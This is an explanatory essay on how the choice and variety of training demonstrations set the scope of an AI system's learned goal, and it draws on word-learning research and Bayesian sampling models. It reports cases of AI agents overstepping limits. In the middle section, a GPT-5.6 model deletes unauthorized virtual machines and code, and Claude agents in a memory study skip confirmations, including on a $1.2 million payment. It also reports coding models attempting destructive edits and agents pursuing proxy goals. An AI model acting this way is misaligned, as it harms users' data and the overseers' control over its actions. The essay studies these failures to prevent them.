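# Choosing demonstrations that fix the intended scope of a learned goal

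## What is the scope of a learned goal, and how can examples leave it open?

Developers usually train modern AI systems on examples rather than specifying what to do in every situation. The behavior learned from those examples then carries over, well or badly, to other situations. When that behavior serves an end, such as reaching the exit of a maze or keeping a user's data safe, researchers say the system has a learned goal. The *scope* of a learned goal is the set of situations in which it governs what the system does. A goal can have the right content but the wrong scope. For example, a system might carefully protect a user's files but readily wipe a database.

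People face a similar problem whenever they learn a word or a rule from a few examples. Cognitive scientists have measured how people's generalizations depend on how many examples they see, how varied the examples are and who chose them. Some of those findings may help developers choose training examples, but how much they help depends partly on how AI systems learn from examples.

### How a system gets a goal from examples

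Developers first pre-train a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, on an enormous quantity of text, images and audio, which gives it broad knowledge. They do most of the deliberate shaping of its behavior afterwards, in the stage that the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls post-training. Post-training methods differ mainly in the form of their examples.

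A *demonstration* is a recorded situation paired with what the system should do in it, which may be to take no action. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the strengths of the connections in the model's neural network until the demonstrated behavior becomes likely in the recorded situations. OpenAI fine-tuned o3 Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, partly on datasets meant to teach its "decision boundaries on confirmations and refusals", which means when to check with the user and when to decline.

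A *preference comparison* is a pair of responses or behaviors with a judgment of which is better. For example, someone sees an assistant delete a folder immediately in one version and ask first in another, and marks the second as better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns many such judgments into rewards for the preferred kind of output and penalties for the other. Developers often do this through a reward model, a second network that predicts the judgments. The reward model then generalizes the judgments to outputs that nobody compared, and the system generalizes what it learned from the resulting scores to situations that nobody tried.

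Developers can also reward outcomes directly, by having a program score what the system does instead of a person judging each output. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they ran into edits that a user had made during a task. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. This is a sensible fix for one kind of data loss, but the reward does not determine whether the model also learns to avoid dropping database tables or overwriting backups, which depends on how it generalizes.

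A behavior that developers reward only under one condition can also spread to others they didn't intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave high scores to metaphors about them. OpenAI applied that reward only with the Nerdy setting on, yet creature mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion with it off. Later training on the models' own outputs, some of which mentioned goblins, may have reinforced the habit, so the case does not isolate a single cause.

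Examples can leave most of a goal's scope open. Suppose an assistant can take 100 kinds of action and must, for each kind, either ask the user first or go ahead. Examples that cover one kind fix one of the 100 answers. That leaves $2^{99}$ rules, about $6 \times 10^{29}$, that fit every example, and a thousand more examples of the same kind would not rule out any of them. Each of these rules is a *hypothesis*, meaning a candidate goal that fits the examples so far. Most are contrived, and a learner with any preference for simple rules will never adopt them, but a few are simple, and the learner may adopt the wrong one of those.

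### The assistant that asks before deleting files

Suppose developers are training a computer-using assistant, a program that operates someone's machine through the screen, keyboard and command line. They want it to ask the user before any action that is hard to undo, but every demonstration they collect shows it asking before it deletes files.

The intended rule covers much more than deletion. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes instructions that require confirmation before an agent drops database tables, downgrades software packages, changes permissions on shared infrastructure, sends messages, or force-pushes code, which can overwrite the shared copy of a project. But the rule doesn't cover every action. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which presents a system for agents that work alongside a person, gives its approval checker examples in which sending an email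 or making a purchase needs approval but opening a file does not. Both documents state the rule in words, while the assistant in the example has only its demonstrations to learn from.

It may learn the goal its developers intended, a narrower one (ask before deletions), or a broader one (ask before everything). Or it may learn to ask when a warning box appears, if the operating system happened to show one in every recorded deletion. The table shows what each goal requires.

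| Situation | Ask if hard to undo (intended) | Ask before deletions | Ask before everything | Ask if a warning box appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file for good; warning box | ask | ask | ask | ask |
| Delete a backup by script; no box | ask | ask | ask | go ahead |
| Send an email; no box | ask | go ahead | ask | go ahead |
| Open a file; no box | go ahead | go ahead | ask | go ahead |
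| Change a file's extension; warning box | go ahead | go ahead | ask | ask |

Only the top row is in the training data, and all four goals call for the same behavior there. The three unintended ones are *proxy goals*, which are unintended goals that call for nearly the same behavior as the intended one during training. A *distinguishing example* is a training situation in which the intended goal and a rival goal call for different behavior. The email is a distinguishing example against "ask before deletions" and the warning-box rule, but not against "ask before everything".

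Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the idea an exact form for reinforcement learning. Their unit is a level, one configuration of the environment, such as a single maze layout. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the reward that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) can expect in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing when

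$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, when every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training in such a level can never penalize a system for pursuing the proxy perfectly, since the proxy earns full marks. The definition runs in one direction only. It asks whether chasing the proxy costs anything under the true goal, because that cost is what training could use to push the system off the proxy.

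### Nested and cross-cutting rivals

A learned goal can be too narrow or too broad, and the two errors call for different remedies. Let $I$ be the set of situations in which the assistant should ask, and $L$ the set in which it does ask after training. The learned goal is too narrow if $L$ is missing situations in $I$, and too broad if $L$ includes situations outside $I$. Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) use the same set difference in *The Memory Trap* to define overgeneralization by AI agents.

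Rivals are nested when one set lies wholly inside the other, as Dalmatians lie inside dogs and dogs inside animals. Deletions lie inside hard-to-undo actions, which lie inside all actions. (This assumes that deletion is permanent. With a recycle bin, "ask before deletions" would stick out past the intended rule a little.)

For nested rivals, the important property of the examples is their *spread*, or how much of a category or range of situations they cover. A demonstration of the assistant asking before it sends an email rules out "ask before deletions", and demonstrations of it asking before a purchase and a software downgrade rule out other narrow rules. But this kind of spread can only rule out goals that are too narrow. "Ask before everything" has the assistant ask in every situation where it should, so no number of asking demonstrations can contradict it. Developers can contradict it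 by including demonstrations of the assistant opening a file without asking. Alternatively, the learner can reason about how someone picked the examples. If they come from the true category, each further example makes the smaller categories that fit them more probable relative to larger ones, which is the size principle.

The warning-box rule overlaps only partly with the intended goal. Some hard-to-undo actions bring up no warning box, and some harmless ones do, so a goal learned this way can be both too narrow and too broad. More variety among the actions may not fix this. The developers could add hundreds of emails, purchases and database changes, but if each one came with a warning box, the examples would still fit the rule. To break the correlation, the developers need to find situations where a hard-to-undo action brings up no box or a harmless action brings one up.

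It helps to break the link between the box and hard-to-undo actions in both directions. Asking before sending an email when no box appears rules out "ask only if a box appears", but not "ask if the action is hard to undo or a box appears". Changing a file's extension without asking, even though a box appears, rules out the second rule because the change is easy to undo.

Varied examples can still leave a goal's scope open if they vary in the wrong ways. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in computer-generated mazes. The maze layout and the line's position varied, but the target was always both yellow and a line. They then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time.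 Either choice was consistent with its training, so whether it learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things.

The agent favored color so consistently that the learner's own biases seem to settle what the examples leave open. Langosco and colleagues expect systems to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they bring reward more often. By that reasoning, an assistant might learn to respond to the warning box rather than to whether an action can be undone. The box looks much the same every time it appears, whereas the assistant has to work out whether an action can be undone from what the action would do.

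### Wrong goal or lack of skill

An assistant with the right goal can still make a bad deletion through a failure of capability. For example, it may want to ask before hard-to-undo actions but not know that a certain command discards unsaved work. In *goal misgeneralization*, the system stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal, as when a game-playing agent in the CoinRun experiment runs skillfully past the coin it was supposed to collect. Langosco and colleagues separate the two formally by comparing how probable the agent's path is if it pursues some goal with how probable it is under a policy that pursues none. They count low reward together with a path that looks goal-directed as goal misgeneralization. They consider this potentially the more dangerous failure, since a capable agent can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

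Bengio and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, another source of wrong goals, in which developers give the system a poor stand-in for what they want. Each deletion demonstration correctly shows what the developers want, but the assistant can still learn the wrong rule.

Two incidents with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models roughly illustrate the difference between lack of skill and a wrong goal. In July 2026, Willison (2026) posted Thibault Sottiaux's explanation of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, and had then deleted the home folder by mistake. The plan was harmless, but the model carried it out badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which a user had authorized the deletion of three named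 virtual machines. The model could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding work to a mix of overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Here the model seems to have stretched a permission past its scope, though we can't rule out from a single log that it was simply confused about which machines the user meant. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model.

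Controlled comparisons make the distinction clearer. Liang and colleagues had Claude models perform minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, for users who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models wrote notes to themselves, which the researchers loaded into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes, so they knew how to check. With notes, the rate rose to between 66% and 81% for Sonnet and between 35% and 58% for Opus. Many of the notes were too broad, but raw transcripts of the chores, without notes, still produced rates of 10% to 60%. The experiment changed the models' memory rather than their training, and its lesson, "don't ask", was the reverse of the assistant's, "ask before hard-to-undo actions". But in both cases the error was in the lesson's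 scope, which became too broad in the first and too narrow in the second.

If the goal is too narrow, the assistant can do lasting damage without asking first, as when an agent in those simulations sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. If the goal is too broad, the assistant interrupts people so often that they approve requests by reflex, including dangerous ones.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures in support of a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check.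 The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, so people guarding their own files may well do better. These caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily, and the decline means an assistant that asks before everything can end up protecting its user about as poorly as one that seldom asks.

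## How does the spread of examples set how far people generalize?

When a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "dog", the word could mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. Like the assistant, the child has to choose among nested hypotheses, mostly from examples of what the word covers. Yet two- and three-year-olds often work out roughly what a word means from a handful of examples. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) presents a mathematical model of how a learner could do this and compares it with the choices of adults and preschool children.

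### From examples to a probability

Suppose somebody points at a Dalmatian and calls it a *fep*. The learner starts with hypotheses about which set of objects the word covers, and gives each hypothesis $h$ a prior, $p(h)$, which is how probable that meaning seems before any examples. Most conceivable meanings, such as "all dogs except Labradors", get a prior of zero or close to it.

Next comes the likelihood, the probability of seeing these particular examples if the hypothesis is true. Xu and Tenenbaum assume strong sampling, meaning that the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word really covers. If $h$ covers $|h|$ objects, the chance of picking any particular one is $1/|h|$. For a set $X$ of $n$ independent examples, the likelihood is

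$$p(X\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

as long as every example lies inside $h$. If even one lies outside, the likelihood is zero.

This formula is the size principle. If there were 50 dogs for every Dalmatian, one Dalmatian would be 50 times as probable under the meaning "Dalmatian" as under the meaning "dog", and three would be 125,000 times as probable. If *fep* meant any dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence for three random feps to all be Dalmatians, even though the second and third don't rule out any meaning that the first left open.

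Bayes' rule then combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the examples:

$$p(h\mid X)=\frac{p(X\mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'}p(X\mid h')\,p(h')}$$

The learner still has to decide whether some new object $y$ is a fep. Writing $C$ for the set of things the word covers, the probability is the sum of the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include $y$:

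$$p(y\in C\mid X)=\sum_{h\,\ni\,y}p(h\mid X)$$

A terrier fits the hypotheses "dog" and "animal" but not "Dalmatian", so the probability that it is a fep is the sum of the posteriors of "dog" and "animal". Generalization falls off gradually as objects get less like the examples when several hypotheses have substantial posteriors, but looks more like following a rule when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability.

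This works only if the learner's prior favors some categories over others. If a learner gave every possible set of objects the same prior, its best hypothesis under the size principle would be the smallest set that fits the examples. That set is always the examples themselves, so the learner would not extend the word to anything new. If it summed over all the hypotheses instead, it would have no reason to treat one unseen object differently from another, so a second Dalmatian would be exactly as likely to be a fep as a truck is. An assistant that learned this way from one demonstration, with 100 kinds of action to consider, would give each of the other 99 a probability just under one half of being within the goal's scope, whether the action was dropping a database or opening a file.

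### What adults and children did with one example and with three

In Xu and Tenenbaum's first experiment, 22 students at MIT and Stanford saw one or three labeled examples of a new word, then looked through 24 photographs and picked out the other things it applied to. If the example was a Dalmatian, the photographs showed two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used peppers and trucks in the same way.

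Psychologists call a category like "dog" basic-level because people usually name things at that level. "Dalmatian" is subordinate and "animal" is superordinate. The table gives the share of basic-level and superordinate matches that people accepted, averaged over the animals, vegetables and vehicles. The children's figures come from the third experiment, with 36 three- and four-year-olds.

| Labeled examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
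|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three near-identical dogs | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three kinds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Adults nearly always extended the word to other members of the same subordinate category, 96% of the time after one example and 95% after three near-identical ones. They chose other kinds of dog 76% of the time after seeing one Dalmatian, but only 16% after seeing three, although "dog" still fit every example. After seeing three different kinds of dog, they chose other dogs 91% of the time, and after three kinds of animal, most extended the word to animals in general. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the drop from 76% to 16% still occurs when the experimenter presents the examples differently.

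The children's results were less clear at first. In the second experiment, 36 other preschoolers chose freely from 24 toys. Three near-identical examples cut their basic-level choices from 31% to 13%, but three kinds of dog raised them only to 47%, not a statistically reliable increase. Xu and Tenenbaum suspected that some children were reluctant to pick more than a few toys. In the third experiment, the experimenter held up ten toys in turn and asked "Is this a fep?" about each, and the children's pattern of answers was much closer to the adults'.

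That experiment also controlled for how often children heard the word. The experimenter labeled one toy three times in the one-example condition and three toys once each in the three-example condition. Children accepted 40% of basic-level matches after one toy and 6% after three near-identical toys. They seem to have counted separate examples rather than labelings, so in the model's terms, repeating an example adds little or nothing to $n$.

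Simpler accounts of learning have trouble explaining these results. A learner that only rules out hypotheses the examples contradict should generalize the same way from three Dalmatians as from one. A learner that tracks how often features occur with the word has the same problem, because "dog" features and "Dalmatian" features were both present every time. Xu and Tenenbaum extend this objection to standard neural networks, though they acknowledge that someone could build a version of the size principle into one.

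A learner could also adopt the narrowest natural category that fits. This matches people's choices well after three examples but is far too cautious after one, when people pick most of the other dogs. A learner that chooses the single most probable category, taking priors into account, can generalize from one dog to all dogs. But it would generalize the same way from three kinds of dog, whereas adults became more willing to accept other dogs. The full Bayesian model predicts this increase because "Dalmatian" keeps some probability after one Dalmatian and drops to zero once a terrier appears.

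To test the model, Xu and Tenenbaum needed sizes and priors for the categories. They had the same students rate the similarity of pairs of objects, and used the ratings to sort the objects into a tree of nested clusters. They used the average dissimilarity within a cluster as its size, and gave higher priors to clusters that were well separated from their neighbors. The model's predictions correlated with the adults' choices at 0.89. When they multiplied the priors of the basic-level categories by ten, the correlation rose to 0.99.

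The correlation is limited evidence for the model because it involves only twelve averages (four kinds of example set at three levels), and Xu and Tenenbaum chose the factor of ten because it fit them best. They had also asked the students to base their similarity ratings on the same aspects that had guided their word choices. The changes between the rows of the table are stronger evidence.

The extra factor didn't improve the fit for children, who were much less likely than adults to generalize from one dog to all dogs. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may prefer the basic level because of their long experience with how people use words. If so, the prior that lets people generalize well from one example is partly learned, and a learner with a different history could draw a different conclusion from the same example.

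*Anticipated variability increases generalization of predictive learning* (Ram, Grinfeld and Liberman, 2024) found that people also generalized more broadly from what they had learned when they expected future cases to vary more. This expectation could come from instructions or from a longer delay before they would have to apply what they had learned.

### The assistant's deletions in numbers

The same arithmetic applies to the assistant that should ask before hard-to-undo actions. Suppose it can meet 100 types of situation. Forty involve a hard-to-undo action, and 10 of those 40 involve a deletion. The three candidate rules are to ask before deletions, to ask before any hard-to-undo action, and to ask before everything. Suppose their priors are in the ratio 1:10:1, which gives the intended rule the same tenfold advantage that Xu and Tenenbaum gave to basic-level categories for adults.

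After one demonstration of asking before a deletion, each rule's weight is its prior divided by its size:

$$1\times\tfrac{1}{10}=0.1,\qquad 10\times\tfrac{1}{40}=0.25,\qquad 1\times\tfrac{1}{100}=0.01$$

Dividing each by the total, 0.36, gives posteriors of about 0.28, 0.69 and 0.03. The assistant gives the highest probability to the intended rule, mostly because of its prior.

After three deletions, the sizes are cubed. The weights become $1/1{,}000$, $10/64{,}000$ and $1/1{,}000{,}000$, and the deletion rule's posterior rises to 0.86. If the three demonstrations instead show a deletion, an email and a purchase, the deletion rule's posterior is zero. The last two columns below show the probability that the assistant should ask in two new situations, calculated by adding up the posteriors.

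| Demonstrations of asking | Ask before deletions | Ask if hard to undo | Ask before everything | Should ask before force-pushing code | Should ask before opening a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deletion | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Three deletions | 0.86 | 0.14 | under 0.01 | 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Deletion, email, purchase | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The figures for force-pushing code are similar to the adults' choices of other dogs (76%, 16% and 91%), partly by design, given the choice of priors. With equal priors for the three rules, the figure for force-pushing after one deletion would be only 0.26, which is closer to how the children behaved.

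Collecting more of the same demonstrations makes this learner favor the narrow rule more strongly. Each further deletion multiplies the odds of the narrow rule over the intended one by four, the ratio of their sizes. After ten deletions the odds are about 100,000 to 1, so the tenfold prior in favor of the intended rule hardly matters. If developers noticed the assistant failing to ask before force-pushing and responded by recording more deletions, they would make the problem worse.

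Varied demonstrations also count against the broad rule of asking before everything, even though they never contradict it. Each further demonstration of asking before a hard-to-undo action multiplies the odds of the intended rule over the broad one by 2.5. This only happens if the learner assumes that the developers drew their demonstrations from the situations where it should ask. Otherwise, the size principle doesn't apply, and the odds between the two rules stay at 10 to 1 however many demonstrations of asking the learner sees.

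Three rules are too few to show how varied the demonstrations need to be, because one email among a hundred deletions is enough to eliminate the deletion rule. Suppose there is a fourth rule, "ask before deletions and outgoing messages", which covers 15 types of situation and has the same low prior as the deletion rule. After two deletions and an email, the fourth rule has a posterior of 0.65 and the intended rule has 0.34. Replacing one of the deletions with a purchase eliminates the fourth rule and returns the intended rule to 0.99. Developers therefore need to cover the intended range well enough that no natural smaller category fits the demonstrations, and adding a single example of a different type may not be enough.

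It also isn't obvious how to measure a rule's size. The calculation treats all types of situation as equally common. If 90% of the hard-to-undo actions people ask for were deletions, three deletions in a row would be unsurprising under the intended rule, and that rule would still be favored over the deletion rule by about 7 to 1. How strongly repeated deletions point to the deletion rule therefore depends on how common the learner believes other hard-to-undo actions are.

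### How general is the size principle?

Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments tested only word learning and used familiar categories. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, looked for the principle in people's judgments of similarity. They treated each feature as a hypothesis because a feature such as "has wings", like a hypothesis, picks out a set of objects. Two objects seem alike to the extent that they share features, and under the size principle, rarer features should count for more. Two birds that are both attracted to shiny objects should therefore seem more alike than two birds that both have wings.

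If $|h_k|$ objects have feature $k$, its weight $w_k$ in similarity judgments should be proportional to $1/|h_k|$. On a logarithmic scale that is a straight line with a slope of −1:

$$\log w_k=-\log|h_k|+c$$

Peterson and Griffiths estimated the weights from people's similarity ratings for 32 sets of words and five sets of photographs. Weight and size were negatively correlated in 36 of the 37 sets, as the principle predicts. The average correlation was −0.43 in one group of 15 word sets, −0.63 in the other 17, and about −0.42 for the photographs.

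The figure of −0.63 probably overstates how well the principle holds, because in many of those 17 sets only a few features got any weight. The fish set's correlation of −1.00, for example, came from just two features, and two points always lie on a line. Almost none of the 17 correlations was statistically significant on its own, although their average was. The results for the photographs and the larger word sets are weaker but more believable. Even there, the slopes were usually much shallower than −1 and varied a good deal, and Peterson and Griffiths couldn't find out why.

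This is decent evidence that people give more weight to smaller categories. It doesn't test the other half of the principle, the exponent $n$, because a judgment about one pair of objects can't show how quickly people narrow their guesses as they see more examples. Experiments like Xu and Tenenbaum's are still the best evidence for that.

Peterson and Griffiths suggest that the principle could be a universal law, expected in "any intelligent agent". They rely partly on a 2010 argument by Navarro and Perfors that the principle can arise without random sampling. If a learner picks out features whose members closely resemble one another, smaller features still get more weight. But the ratings in all 37 sets came from people. The photograph study used a neural network only to describe what was in the pictures, so it doesn't show whether the network itself would generalize this way.

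### One unusual example

People can also settle on a narrow meaning after a single example, if the example is unusual enough. *The blowfish effect* (Emberson et al., 2019) found that four- to five-year-olds and adults tended to give a word a narrower meaning when they saw it applied to an atypical member of a category. Participants saw one or three examples of a new word and then chose from 12 images, of which two matched the examples, two came from the same broader category and eight were unrelated (Fuller-Wright, 2019, *The 'blowfish effect'*). A single salmon suggested that *zak* meant "fish", and three salmon suggested "salmon". But after seeing a single blowfish, children were more likely to choose "blowfish" than "fish".

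Emberson and colleagues also replicated the suspicious-coincidence effect, and found that the effect of an unusual example was about as strong and independent of it. The size principle can explain the difference between one salmon and one blowfish only if blowfish are a much smaller category. The Bayesian model can explain it more naturally through the prior. Xu and Tenenbaum already gave higher priors to categories that stand apart from their neighbors, and blowfish stand out from other fish more than salmon do.

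This would make it risky to teach the assistant with a single dramatic demonstration. Suppose the only example shows it asking before it wipes an entire disk. If disk wiping is distinctive enough for "ask before wiping a disk" to get the same prior as the deletion rule, the narrow rule's posterior is 0.74, because it covers only one type of situation, while the intended rule's is 0.18. An ordinary file deletion wouldn't invite such a narrow reading, because no one would single out "ask before deleting a text file" as a category. Nobody in these experiments was learning a goal, so the numbers only illustrate how the effect could carry over.

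### Number, differences, surroundings and timing

Spread is only one of the things researchers mean when they talk about varied examples. Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed research on the subject across many fields. They found that more varied input usually makes learning harder at first but leads to more general and robust performance later. Cosmos' *The variation advantage* lists the four kinds of variability they distinguish, using a tennis player who is practicing serves:

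- Numerosity is how many different examples there are, such as the number of places on the court the player aims at.
- Heterogeneity is how much the examples differ from one another.
- Situational diversity is variety in the surroundings, such as a new opponent or a different court.
- Scheduling is the order and spacing of practice.

For the assistant, recording ten file deletions instead of one raises numerosity, while recording a deletion, an email and a purchase raises heterogeneity. Recording the same deletion on several operating systems, with and without a warning box, adds situational diversity. *The role of variability* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2022) reviews over 150 studies and notes that nobody has directly compared the four kinds of variability. Advice to "use more varied data" is therefore vaguer than it sounds. Two of the kinds even worked against each other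 in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiments, where people generalized less from three near-identical dogs than from one, despite the higher numerosity.

*Using Theory to Drive Intervention Efficacy* describes a study in which Plante and colleagues taught a point of grammar to children with developmental language disorder. Some children heard 24 different verbs once each, and others heard 12 verbs twice each, so the groups differed in the variety of verbs but not in the number of presentations. Only the children who heard 24 different verbs showed an effect of the treatment.

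Situational diversity is the kind of variety relevant to rival interpretations like "ask if a warning box appears". One explanation the Max Planck Institute gives for the benefits of variety is that it shows learners which features matter. A feature that changes from example to example while the right answer stays the same probably isn't relevant. But varying just any irrelevant feature may not be enough. *Task-Irrelevant Phase but not Contrast Variability Unlocks Generalization in Visual Perceptual Learning* reports that varying a visual pattern's phase, an irrelevant property, helped people's training carry over to other parts of the visual field, while varying its contrast, also irrelevant, did not. The study was small and tried only a narrow range of each property. Still, its result fits the warning-box case, where varying file names or screen colors would not help.

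If every training example looks the same, a learner can rely on any feature they share and do well almost immediately. Varied examples slow the start because many of those features stop predicting the answer, and the learner needs more examples to find the ones that still do. The learner also has more to remember. The institute adds that varied training makes learners reconstruct what they learned earlier, which takes effort but may be part of why the knowledge lasts.

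Hulme, Begum and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity of narrative context disrupts the early stage of learning*, measured how much varied contexts hinder early learning in 100 adults. Each participant read about eight invented things, such as a purple, high-calorie carrot called a *flam*. Five paragraphs introduced five facts about each thing, and the paragraphs either told one continuous story or came from five unrelated stories. The facts were the same in both versions. In a test minutes later, participants recalled an average of 2.76 of the five facts from the single stories and 2.39 from the unrelated ones.

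Participants had rated both versions about equally easy to understand, which suggests that the difficulty was in remembering. Hulme and colleagues think a continuous story takes less effort to follow and lets people connect the new facts to a single account. They did not test whether the varied version later helped people with new contexts.

*Contextual diversity during word learning through reading benefits generalisation of learned meanings* describes an eye-tracking study that measured reading both during training and afterwards. Some readers met a new word in the same sentence four times, and others met it in four different sentences. During training, readers looked longer at the words in varied sentences. Afterwards, in new sentences that gave no clue to the meaning, they spent less time looking at those words than at the words from repeated sentences. Boredom may explain part of this,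 since readers have little reason to pay attention to a sentence they are seeing for the fourth time.

If AI training showed the same pattern, a developer could easily pick the wrong set of demonstrations by comparing a narrow set with a more varied one early on, using test cases much like the training ones. The narrow set would look better, and its weakness would show only in new kinds of situations.

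Variety doesn't help every learner. *High or low?*, a study of how people learn the sounds of a second language, discusses two earlier experiments on languages in which a word's pitch changes its meaning. Training with several speakers gave no overall advantage over less varied training. Only learners who were already good at hearing differences in pitch benefited from the extra voices, presumably because they could pick out what stayed the same across voices. An assistant might have a similar problem. A deletion, an email and a purchase have little in common on the screen, so it can infer the intended rule from them only if it can already tell that all three are hard to undo.

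## Does it matter who chose the examples and in what order they came?

After three deletions, the assistant favored "ask before deletions" because it assumed its developers had picked the demonstrations from situations where it should ask. Suppose they had instead recorded an ordinary week of computer use and marked each action "ask" or "go ahead" afterwards. Three deletions in a row would then reflect what people happened to do that week and wouldn't be evidence that the rule covers only deletions.

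### Strong and weak sampling

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, separate two assumptions a learner can make about where examples come from. Strong sampling is the one behind the size principle. Under weak sampling, someone picks the examples at random from everything, then labels each one correctly as inside or outside. If there are $N$ objects in all, the probability of a set $X$ of $n$ positive examples is then

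$$p_{\text{weak}}(X\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

as long as hypothesis $h$ fits every example, and zero otherwise. The size of the hypothesis no longer appears. Every hypothesis that fits gets the same likelihood, which cancels out of Bayes' rule. All the learner can do is cross off the hypotheses that some example contradicts and rescale the rest.

The table reworks the assistant's example, with the same 100 types of situation and the same priors of 1:10:1. The last column gives the intended rule's posterior under strong sampling for comparison. (There, demonstrations of going ahead come at random from the situations the rule doesn't cover.)

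| Demonstrations | Weak: ask before deletions | Weak: ask if hard to undo | Weak: ask before everything | Strong: ask if hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Asks before three deletions | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Asks before a deletion, an email and a purchase | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Asks before three deletions; opens a document without asking | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.19 |
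| Asks before a deletion and an email; opens a document without asking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Under weak sampling, the prior stays the same whether the learner sees three deletions or three hundred. The email and the purchase eliminate the narrow rule, but only a negative example, such as opening a document without asking, counts against the broad one.

The weak-sampling learner looks better after three deletions only because its prior already favored the right answer. With equal priors, it would still give each rule a probability of one third, however many deletions it saw. It would then put the probability that it should ask at 0.67 for force-pushing code and 0.33 for opening a file.

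A learner can also be wrong about how its examples were chosen. If it assumes that the developers hand-picked the week's recording, it concludes from three chance deletions that only deletions matter. If it treats a hand-picked set as a chance recording, it misses what the developers implied by never showing it asking before something harmless. Negative examples rule out the broad rule under either assumption, so they are worth including when nobody knows which one the learner makes.

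### Examples from a teacher and examples one picks oneself

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people make this distinction in a companion study, also from 2007. Everyone began with one labeled object. Then either a teacher who knew what the word meant pointed out two more, or participants picked two more themselves and learned that they were right. The analysis compared people in both conditions who ended up with three examples from one narrow category. When participants deliberately pick two more objects just like the first, they create the coincidence themselves, so it isn't suspicious. The Bayesian model therefore predicts broader generalization when people pick for themselves.

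Both adults and children behaved that way. The difference for 14 adults was $d = 1.49$, where $d$ measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. That is a very large effect for psychology, but its 95% confidence interval was 0.01 to 2.97, so the true effect could be close to zero. For 24 children, the difference was 1.21, with an interval of 0.19 to 2.23.

Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, ran the adult experiment five more times, four times online and once in person. All five results pointed in the same direction, but only the last two were statistically significant:

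| Replication | Participants analyzed | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1: online, no picture of a teacher | 195 | 0.17 |
| 2: online, with a picture of a teacher | 90 | 0.33 |
| 3: in person | 31 | 0.45 |
| 4: online, objects closer to the originals | 140 | 0.59 |
| 5: exact repeat of the fourth, preregistered | 347 | 0.71 |

Pooling these with the two original experiments gave $d = 0.53$, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.78. By the usual conversion, people who picked the examples themselves had about 2.6 times the odds of extending the word beyond the narrow category. The original adult figure implied about 15 times the odds.

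Lewis and Frank warn against reading the table as a list of improvements to the method that each strengthened the effect, because the last two experiments were identical and their results still differed by almost as much as those of the first two. They do have a theoretical reason to expect stronger results from the later objects, which formed more distinct narrow categories.

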